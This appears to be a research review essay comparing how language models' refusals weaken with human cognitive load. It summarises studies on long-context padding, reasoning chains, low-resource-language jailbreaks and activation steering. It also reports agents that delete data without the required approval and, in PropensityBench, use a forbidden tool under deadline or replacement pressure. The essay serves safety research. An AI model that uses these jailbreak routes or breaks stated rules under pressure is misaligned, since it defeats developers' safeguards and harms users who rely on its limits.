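- coherent text, mostly from Wikipedia, on the topic of the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The padding came either before the task, as if left over from earlier work, or after it. A rubric measured how much of the task the agent completed, and another language model judged whether it had refused. The table shows the results when the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

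| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its window | fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

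Hadeliya and colleagues give two different figures for how far Grok's refusal rate falls. In the abstract, it drops to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. In the results section, it drops to half of the original 80%, which would be about 40% and still a large fall.

But Grok did not become more harmful as it refused less. Its scores on harmful tasks collapsed along with its scores on benign ones, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. At 200,000 tokens it had largely stopped refusing but did nothing useful. Refusals began to decline much earlier, after about 5,000 tokens, so at some lengths Grok refused less and could still complete tasks. If length acted like load, its scores on harmful tasks should have risen at those lengths, but they stayed close to their level without padding.

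GPT-4.1-nano changed in the opposite direction, refusing more often while its performance on benign tasks halved. Its refusals are also hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A confused agent may say that it cannot help. The model refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, although its abilities had deteriorated further.

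DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to showing a load effect in this study. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly fewer of the harmful tasks and completed slightly more of them, but the effect reversed near the limit of the context window. Its ability on benign tasks dropped little across the whole range of padding lengths.

The amount of text also mattered less than we would expect if dilution were the only cause. With padding of the same length, GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmful tasks fell least with unrelated fiction, more with related text, more still with random tokens, and most with the lists of other tasks. Padding before the task lowered performance less than padding after it in both models tested with the two positions. When the padding comes after the task, the model has to use instructions that come before the padding while it works.

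Sometimes the agent refused only after calling one or more tools. In Grok, these delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals as the padding grew, which suggests that the model took longer to recognise a harmful task, or recognised it only on reaching the harmful step. This evidence is weak because few refusals were delayed. The researchers also accessed the models through outside services, which may apply their own safety filters.

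Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that meaningless filler can also weaken refusal, though other parts of their prompts were not neutral.

### Stated and unstated harm

Newer models still give mostly safe answers in long contexts when the harmful request is stated explicitly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 100 harmful requests, each stated word for word, either alone or within a long text taken from books. They counted an answer as unsafe only if it fulfilled the request completely. On average, 100% of answers were safe with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout.

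Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, falling from 100% to 72% and then 55%. The larger Gemini 3 Pro was still at 96% with 64,000 tokens. The effect of length on refusal therefore varies between models, even those from the same developer.

Fu and colleagues report how well one model, GPT-OSS-20B, handled harmless requests hidden in the same way. As the text grew to 64,000 tokens, its accuracy on these requests fell from 95% to 75%, while its safety on harmful requests fell only from 100% to 99%. Ordinary competence suffered far more than control, which is the opposite of what load does to people. The comparison is slightly unfair because a model that fails to find a harmful request also counts as safe, but GPT-OSS-20B presumably found most of them and fulfilled only one in a hundred.

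The results differ when the harmful aim is never stated in one place and the model has to infer it. GPT-OSS-20B then answered safely 89% of the time on average with no added text, 67% with 16,000 tokens of neutral book text and 48% with 64,000. It inferred comparable harmless aims correctly in at least 98% of cases at every length. So the added text made the model much less safe without making it noticeably worse at the same kind of inference.

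This is the strongest evidence that length can act as a load, but the effect is less uniform than the example of GPT-OSS-20B suggests. Averaged over all fifteen models, safe answers fell from 55% to 43% with the first 16,000 tokens, then only to 42% at 64,000. More than two-fifths of the answers were unsafe before the researchers added any text, so much of the failure came from the need to infer the aim. The added text also contains the clues to that aim, scattered among irrelevant material, so it may make the harm harder to notice without weakening the model's tendency to refuse when it does notice.

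### Rules in the prompt

Long contexts more consistently affect whether models follow rules that a user or developer writes into the conversation. For *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 scenarios in which an agent receives a safety rule early on. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long stretch of harmless conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the job.

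In long conversations, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation, and in 1.0% when the user repeated it. It finished the task about equally often either way (88.7% and 89.7% of runs). In short conversations, repeating the rule made no difference. The other large models that Shen and colleagues tested followed the same pattern, with unsafe completions in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs when the rule was far back and at most 2.9% when the user repeated it.

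Repeating the rule restored nearly perfect compliance in an equally long conversation, so length had not damaged the agent's ability to follow it. The agent had failed to apply an instruction that was still in its context. Compared with the human experiments, this is more like forgetting a promise than giving in to temptation.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that the effect of a longer conversation also depends on the kind of rule. In a simulated debugging session, twelve models had to follow eight formatting rules, some requiring a piece of text and others forbidding one. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but included a required incident number in every reply. Google's Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule of either kind.

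This resembles a return of suppressed behaviour, since many chat models ordinarily use bullet points and the ban held them back. Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, but the experiment's controls suggest that the meaning of the added text mattered more than its length. About 10,000 tokens of the added context were technical descriptions of cloud software. In the two models for which Gamage substituted descriptions of neutral subjects, similar in length, the meaning of the text accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. There may also be a simpler reason why requirements last, which is that the model can copy the required text from its earlier replies, while obeying a ban leaves nothing comparable to copy.

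Unlike these rules, trained refusals depend on the model's weights, which added text does not change, so they should hold up better than instructions as the context grows. The high scores that Fu and colleagues found for plainly stated requests fit this. If a developer relies on a system prompt for part of a model's restraint, that part could still weaken.

Products sometimes compress long contexts, which can also weaken refusal. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) compares models that read a prompt in full with the same models reading a compressed encoding of it. On one set of harmful requests, compression lowered the refusal rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 42.9% to 31.5%. If a product refuses less in long conversations, the cause may therefore be compression rather than length.

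### Does reasoning use up control or supply it?

Reasoning models lengthen the context themselves by writing out a chain of thought before they answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. In the human experiments, people had more control when they had more time, and those with unlimited time acted on the preference they professed. If reasoning works like extra time, it should strengthen refusal. But a long chain of thought also puts a great deal of other text between the request and the answer.

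The answer depends partly on when the model decides to refuse. An ordinary chat model has to decide by its first word, because it writes nothing beforehand. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied when four open reasoning models decide, using 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed with one another more than answers that shared only a prompt, so at least part of the decision happens during the reasoning.

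They then took prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning chain, cut the chain short after each sentence, and let the model continue, to see when the outcome became fixed. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused, and most of the later reasoning had little effect. Two openings with almost the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over fifteen runs each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome took shape gradually over the chain. OpenAI had trained that model to reason about its safety policy, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues found no record of safety-specific training for the distilled one.

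In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) examined the end of the reasoning chain. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse, and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models the estimate rose, stayed high for most of the chain, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models showed little or no cliff, and in some of them the estimate rose towards the end.

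A small number of attention heads lowered the estimate at that point. When Yin and colleagues disabled them in poorly aligned models, the success rate of attacks fell below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. At first sight, this seems to closely resemble the effect of cognitive load, with an intention to refuse that lasts until the model has to act and then fails.

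But a high classifier score in the middle of the reasoning may mean only that the model represents the request as harmful, not that it intends to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary answers from a general chat dataset, so the two groups differed in topic as well as in whether the model had refused. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) could separate harmful from harmless requests throughout Qwen3-4B's reasoning, but the signals for refusing and complying overlapped there. The plateau before the cliff might therefore show a model that recognised the harm but never settled on refusal.

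Yan and colleagues also compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers in all four models, from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter one, but it also made them more accurate in mathematics. Cognitive load should make a person worse at mathematics, so extra reasoning does not act like cognitive load in these models. When the researchers read the reasoning chains, they found that the models worked out in detail how to carry out the request but overlooked whether they should.

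To test whether length was responsible, Yan and colleagues trained eight models on two sets of mathematical reasoning of similar length. One set contained lazy habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other did not. Training on the lazy set increased harmful answers in all eight models, while training on the other set reduced them in five. The reasoning habits the models practised therefore mattered more than the length of the reasoning.

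Zhao, Fu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) that a refusal signal in a model's activations weakens as the model's reasoning grows longer, but that it changes little for harmless requests.

Other evidence supports the idea that reasoning supplies control. Fu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B on the requests with an unstated harmful aim. With no added text, 72% of its answers were safe at low effort and 92% at high effort. With 64,000 tokens of book text, 12% were safe at low effort and 63% at high effort. The added text thus reduced the share of safe answers by 60 percentage points at low effort and 29 at high effort, roughly as expected if the extra reasoning made up for some of the load.

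They also sorted the failures of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at 16,000 tokens. The model failed to recognise the aim as harmful in 72.7% of its responses at low reasoning effort and 13.0% at high effort. The share in which it gave a warning but still complied fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the aim and recognising its harm may compete for a limited reasoning budget. This is closer to the psychologists' idea of load than anything in the studies of padding, although the evidence from the written reasoning is only a correlation. The extra effort mainly helped the model recognise harm, which is a step before any suppression.

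*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In experiments with several models and kinds of attack, extra computation during answering improved robustness more in models that were already robust. This is similar to the MODE model of human behaviour, in which time to think helps only people who are motivated to use it. A model that has learned to check requests against a policy can use a longer chain of thought to do so, while a model that has learned only to solve problems will use it to solve the harmful problem it was given.

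### Length against the five tests

Length passes the first of the five tests for a true analogue of load more easily than the others. Random tokens, old fiction and encyclopedia articles give a model no reason to comply. But the lists of other tasks that Hadeliya and colleagues used were not content-neutral, because they included harmful tasks. A model's own reasoning is a poorer candidate, since it can contain a plan for carrying out the request.

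Refusal does not weaken steadily as the context gets longer. It fell in one of Hadeliya's agents, rose in another and stayed the same in a third. For requests with an unstated aim, most models lost about as much safety by 16,000 tokens as by 64,000. A capacity that fills up suddenly might explain some of this, but not a rise in refusal.

A longer context also does not usually weaken control more than competence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. It also fell when the relevant facts came directly before the question. Because longer inputs reduce performance in general, only a large fall in refusal suggests that something specific to control has failed. Refusal fell that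 far when GPT-OSS-20B was given unstated requests, but plainly stated requests mostly did not produce so large a fall.

Grok's agents stopped working rather than reverting to earlier behaviour. The unsafe answers that Fu and colleagues counted were coherent and complete, so they were not noise, but they don't establish that earlier behaviour returned. Fu and colleagues did not give the same requests to versions of the models from before post-training, and a generally competent model could also give a coherent harmful answer because it failed to detect the harm in the request.

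Removing the filler helps guardrails. When Chen, Wu and Hu hid everything except the unsafe passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead kept an equal amount of random filler, it fell to 24.0%. But a guardrail classifier gives a single verdict, so this result doesn't show whether a chat model that had begun to comply would go back to refusing once the padding was gone. Neither Hadeliya and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested this by removing the padding partway through a conversation and asking again.

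## Why do models answer in low-resource languages what they refuse in English?

A chat model that refuses an openly harmful request in English will often answer it in a low-resource language, one with little text in the training data. Adding long filler to the request rarely has this effect. Translation is content-neutral in that it adds no argument for complying and no example of it, but it changes the request itself, unlike the eight digits in the snack study.

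### How the gap came to light

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, gave 520 harmful instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4 in English and twelve other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of them in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scottish Gaelic. It complied with at most 14% in any of the eight languages with more training data. The paper's headline figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four low-resource languages.

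Many of the other replies were unclear rather than refusals. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of all replies were unclear. GPT-4 repeated phrases, translated the instruction instead of answering it, or misread it, for example by mistaking a computer "script" for a stage play.

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found the same two changes. Of GPT-4's relevant answers to harmful prompts, 25% to 38% were harmful in each low-resource language and at most 2% in each high-resource one. The share of answers that were relevant fell from nearly 100% in high-resource languages to between 65% and 82% in low-resource ones. Neither team could look inside GPT-4 to see whether it had detected the harm in the requests it answered.

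### Refusal in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, whose activations they could read and change. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. Ten languages each made up more than 1% of it, seven between 0.1% and 1%, and six less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In each language, they tested the models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, most of them machine translations from English.

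| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium | Harmful refused, low | Harmless refused, high-resource | Harmless refused, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 9.8% |

Aziz and colleagues call this the multilingual refusal gap. Most of the gap appears between medium-resource and low-resource languages, and it varies a great deal within the low-resource group. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili and only 1.0% of harmless ones, so its refusals still separated the two well. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there did not depend on whether a request was harmful.

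A second language model judged which replies were refusals. People checked 600 of its verdicts and agreed with 92.5% of them. Most of the errors counted an answer as a refusal, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower. The judge was also told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, so a refusal rate of 44% does not mean that the models gave harmful help in the other 56% of cases.

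### What the activations contain

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm without refusing. The reply looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness score, which is how far a prompt's activations lie along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. They computed this direction, v, from the ten high-resource languages alone, with the same subtraction of averages that Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction, and scaled it to length one. The score of a request x is then

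s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of the request, in one chosen layer. They chose the layer where removing v reduced refusal the most. Removing it there cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore affects refusal as well as tracking harm.

The AUC measures how well the score separates the two kinds of request. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Even in low-resource languages, the AUC was far above chance, and in most of the 23 languages it was above 0.85. In several cases it was high even though the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

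An invented example shows how a lower score can halve the refusals while leaving the separation almost intact. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 1. If harmful requests average μ_H and harmless ones μ_N, and the threshold is τ, then

share of harmful requests refused = Φ(μ_H − τ)

AUC = Φ((μ_H − μ_N)/√2)

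where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Case | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 2 | −1 | 1 | 84% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Low-resource language | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1 | 42% | 1% | 0.92 |
| Same language, lower threshold | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |

The AUC hardly changes because it depends only on the distance between the two means, whereas refusal depends on where the harmful mean lies relative to a threshold that has not changed. Lowering the threshold to −0.2 brings refusal of harmful requests back to 84%, but it also raises refusal of harmless ones to 16%, because the means are now two units apart instead of three. Recalibration can therefore undo the damage caused by the shift, but not the damage caused by the loss of separation.

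The real models differ from this example in one respect. A downward shift should make refusals of harmless requests rarer, but they rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for much of the rise, and without it the low-resource figure is 6.5%. The rest of the rise suggests that models also refuse some requests in these languages for reasons unrelated to harm, perhaps because they cannot understand them.

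### Raising the score

If low scores cause the missing refusals, raising the scores should bring refusals back. Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of v to the activations, and refusal recovered in many low-resource settings. The lower the resource tier, the more they had to add before refusal peaked, as we would expect if the scores had shifted downward.

Adding the direction to every request would also make a model refuse harmless ones. They therefore trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages to decide which requests were harmful. They added v when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. They did not change the model's weights. In a second version, they also calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language being tested. The table gives the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and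 harmless requests, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | No intervention | Classifier from high-resource languages only | With 64 examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the extra examples, refusal rose on average from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Llama got worse without those examples, so the threshold from high-resource languages does not carry over to every model. The intervention also worked on harmful requests written or edited by native speakers of Indonesian and three related regional languages. It raised refusal of these requests from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Poor machine translation is therefore unlikely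 to have produced the whole effect.

Sixty-four examples are far too few to teach a model what harm is, so the information the classifier uses must already have been in the activations. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the remaining failures harmless. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction still did not produce a refusal. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests, yet Qwen did not refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests even with the direction added, so a shifted score cannot be the whole explanation there.

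### Weak understanding or unused recognition?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already traced the problem to an earlier step, the model's representation of requests. They computed the refusal direction separately in several languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and removing one derived from German, Chinese or Thai stopped most refusals in the other languages too. The mechanism for refusing is therefore largely the same in all the languages in which a model refuses reliably. They argue that refusal fails outside English because the representations of harmful and harmless requests are too close together. Aziz and colleagues read this as a claim that the model understands these languages too poorly to represent harm clearly.

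Wang and colleagues support it with the silhouette score, which compares how close each request lies to its own group with how close it lies to the other group. The score is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Since Yoruba had the higher score but far more compliance, this kind of separation can't explain refusal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. The figures would also fit a compact group whose scores are too low to trigger refusal.

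In the study by Wang and colleagues, the harmful requests that models answered lay between those they refused and the harmless ones. A downward shift would put them in the same place, so the two accounts agree on the position but differ on what it means. A request might lie there because the model has only half understood it, or because the model represents the harm in a form that has less effect on refusal.

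A high AUC does not prove that the model represents harm, because the classifier may be detecting something else. In both studies, the harmful requests came from safety-testing collections and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and tone as well as in harm. Given a request in Yoruba, a model could represent a topic such as weapons without representing that someone is asking for help with a crime.

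*Minionese* avoids most of this problem. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that matches it in structure and length and differs only in the harmful phrase, and it includes two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the better-resourced languages, and in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, classifiers still separated the pairs with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers. This suggests that both accounts are right, but about different languages. In moderately resourced languages, the signal for harm is usable but too weak to trigger refusal, while in the least resourced ones much of the signal is missing. Aziz and colleagues found better separation in Yoruba, possibly because their two sets of requests were easier to tell apart, though they also measured it in earlier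 layers.

### A reasoning model built for Indian languages

Poor understanding is a less likely explanation when developers built the model for the languages being tested. Sarvam-30B is an open reasoning model with 30 billion weights, built for English and the major Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using 100 harmful requests and a matched harmless version of each.

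In the middle of the network, the directions for harm in English and in the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The model thus represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, but the signal was stronger in English. The average harmful and average harmless requests were 37.4 apart in English and between 22 and 25 apart in the Indian languages. The weaker signal in the Indian languages resembles the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

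When the model refused, its activations changed mostly in the last layers, and the change was nearly perpendicular to the direction for harm in every layer. Detecting harm and producing a refusal are therefore separate operations in this model. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, in a middle layer, its effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they added it again at each token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. Because there were so few requests, the 65% is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

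They also found where Sarvam-30B may start to process harmful requests differently in English and Indian languages. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks called experts. In the middle layers, many of the experts whose use correlated with harmful requests were the same in English and the Indian languages. By the last layer, hardly any were the same. Perhaps English requests reach experts that have learned to produce a refusal and Hindi requests do not, but nobody has tested this by sending the tokens to different experts.

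One attention component in the last layer worked against refusal. Halving its output restored refusal in 54% of the harmful cases and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Kompella and Mahajan compare this to releasing a brake. The brake here holds back refusal, whereas in the human experiments it holds back the old impulse.

A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also has a late component that produces the refusal and one that opposes it. Qwen complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. It does not reason before answering, so the evidence that refusal builds up while the model writes comes only from Sarvam-30B.

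### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study by Wang and colleagues, and their interventions worked least well in it. Ivanova (2026) therefore repeated their method with three more languages on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

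Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, nearly as much as removing the English direction did, while removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%.

In Bashkir and Tajik, compliance was already so high that a raw increase says little. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of the remaining room for compliance that each intervention used up:

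Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Applying the English direction to Bashkir raised compliance from 0.879 to 0.977. The largest possible increase was 0.121, so Δ is 0.098/0.121, or about 0.81, which is a large effect even though the raw increase was only about ten points. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had Δ values near or below zero on their own languages and on each other's. A direction computed in a language where the model almost never refuses apparently captures little that controls refusal.

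Some refusal signal may exist in these languages at a different depth. The Bashkir refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the English one in the layer Ivanova used for English, but the two were more alike in later layers. The Tajik direction was most like the English one in earlier layers. Separation between harmful and harmless requests also fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir, which supports Wang and colleagues better than their own figures for Yoruba do. The translation reviewers relied on Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages, so mistranslation may explain part of the drop, especially in Bashkir.

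### Is a low-resource language a load?

A model that represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway somewhat resembles a dieter who knows the cake is a bad idea and eats it. The closest account is the one by Petty and colleagues, in which the tag that marks an evaluation as false can arrive too late, whereas the model's harm signal is too weak to make it refuse.

But load uses up a limited resource, and a request in Khmer can be the only text in a model's context, with no second task competing for that resource. The request's harmfulness score is low because of how the model learned to represent Khmer, so giving the model less to do doesn't raise it.

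Results from Sarvam-30B cast doubt on one way to save the analogy with cognitive load, which is to suppose that reading an unfamiliar language is demanding for models, as it is for people. Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model, so it has room to work out what a request means. Even when the request was in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning came from the basic alphabet used for English, and the model still complied with requests that it refused in English.

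Models also lose competence in these languages, so it is hard to show that their control suffers more. On Global-MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested scored between 23% and 35% in the four low-resource languages the exam covers. Scores this close to guessing had little room to fall, so they are weak evidence for Aziz and colleagues' claim that their intervention does no harm to general ability. But poor exam results do not determine how often a model refuses. In Swahili, Gemma scored 28.9% and Qwen 26.9%, while Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen 22.9%.

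### Mismatched generalization

Yong and colleagues explain the gap as mismatched generalization, a kind of failure that Wei and colleagues had described earlier in 2023. Pretraining covers a vast range of text, including some in Zulu, and gives a model abilities across all of it. Safety training covers a much narrower range, mostly in English. The restrictions the model learns from it extend to similar inputs, but not as far as the model's abilities do. If the model can carry out a request that the restrictions don't reach, it does so as it would with any other request. This differs from competing objectives, where the restriction applies but conflicts with another goal the model learned.

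On this reading, training never made answers to harmful requests rare in Zulu, so when a model gives one, no suppressed behaviour is returning. Similarly, a child whose parents forbid swearing in English may keep swearing in French without being distracted or relapsing.

Shen and colleagues' comparison of the pretrained Llama 2 with Meta's safety-trained chat version supports this. In the pretrained model, 77.4% of relevant answers to harmful prompts were harmful in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. In the chat version, the shares were 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap appeared because the training reduced harmful answers much more in high-resource languages. Only 36.8% of the chat version's replies in low-resource languages were relevant, so the 57.0% figure covers a minority of them.

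A lack of safety training in low-resource languages is only part of the explanation. Shen and colleagues also trained the pretrained model themselves on examples of safe answers, translated into every language they tested. The share of harmful answers fell by 20 points in the high-resource languages, to 57.4%, and by about 10 in the low-resource ones, to 70.6%. Training on a single low-resource language helped neither group. They conclude that the bottleneck is in pretraining, because a model that has barely learned a language learns little from safety training in it. This supports the assumption, attributed to Wang and colleagues, that models understand low-resource languages poorly, at least for a small model from 2023 trained on machine-translated examples.

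Safety training did have some effect in low-resource languages, as shown by the 43.9% of harmful requests that the newer models refused and the fall from 80.4% to 57.0% in Llama 2. In Belarusian, for example, Qwen2.5-14B refused about three-quarters of harmful requests, so training may well have made compliance rare but failed to prevent it for some of them. In Tajik, the model complied with more than nine in ten, and there is little sign that it ever learned to refuse.

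## What happens when a trained rule conflicts with another goal?

Sometimes a restriction plainly applies, and the model may even cite it, but following it would mean failing at something else that training rewarded. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this competing objectives in *Jailbroken*. It differs from the case of a model that never learned to refuse in Tajik, which has no restriction to override. Developers had trained the chat models of the time to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. Most requests let a model do all three. Wei and colleagues looked for inputs that force a choice, because refusing would mean continuing the text implausibly or disobeying an otherwise innocent instruction.

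Their attacks, which used this idea and mismatched generalization, succeeded on more than 96% of harmful requests to models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. As a control, they reversed the instructions that created one of the conflicts, and GPT-4 gave no restricted answers. This supported their explanation, since it showed that extra instructions alone were not the cause.

Those models are long out of date, but the argument is still in use. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what training optimises. Of the three objectives, only plausible continuation predates post-training, which adds instruction following and refusal. When a model obeys an instruction it was trained to refuse, one behaviour learned in post-training has overridden another, and behaviour from before post-training need not have returned. Wei and colleagues suspected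 that the older objective also plays a part, because a model that has begun an answer tends to finish it, but they could not check without access to the weights.

### Lapse or choice

In the MODE model's terms, load removes the opportunity for control, whereas a competing goal changes the motive. A language model that breaks a trained rule under pressure may therefore be choosing rather than lapsing, in the sense that the rule still has its usual influence on the output but another goal outweighs it. Choice in this sense implies nothing about experience or free will.

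A toy model makes the difference clearer. Let g be the pull of the goal, r the weight of the rule, and a the degree to which the rule bears on the decision at hand, from 0 to 1. The model breaks the rule when

g > a × r

Suppose r is 10, g is 4 and a is 1. The model follows the rule because a × r is 10, which is more than g. If load lowers a to 0.3, a × r falls to 3 and the model breaks the rule. It also breaks the rule if a stays at 1 but pressure raises g to 12. The two violations look the same to an observer, but a reminder that brings a back to 1 fixes only the first, which is a lapse, and not the second, which is a choice. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, repeating a forgotten rule restored almost perfect compliance, so those failures were lapses.

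### A forbidden tool under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) varied pressure while keeping the task fixed. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two simulated tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and state the damage it would do. The permitted tool returns an error every time, so the agent can finish only by breaking the rule.

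The agent first works from the task message alone for up to twelve turns, as a no-pressure baseline. Twelve more rounds follow, each opening with a more urgent message than the last, such as one about a deadline or a plan to replace the agent. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the rounds run out. For six of the twelve models, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent used the tool. The last column is a calculation explained below.

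| Model | No pressure | All rounds | All rounds, tool renamed | Most that repetition could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 37.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 99.8% |

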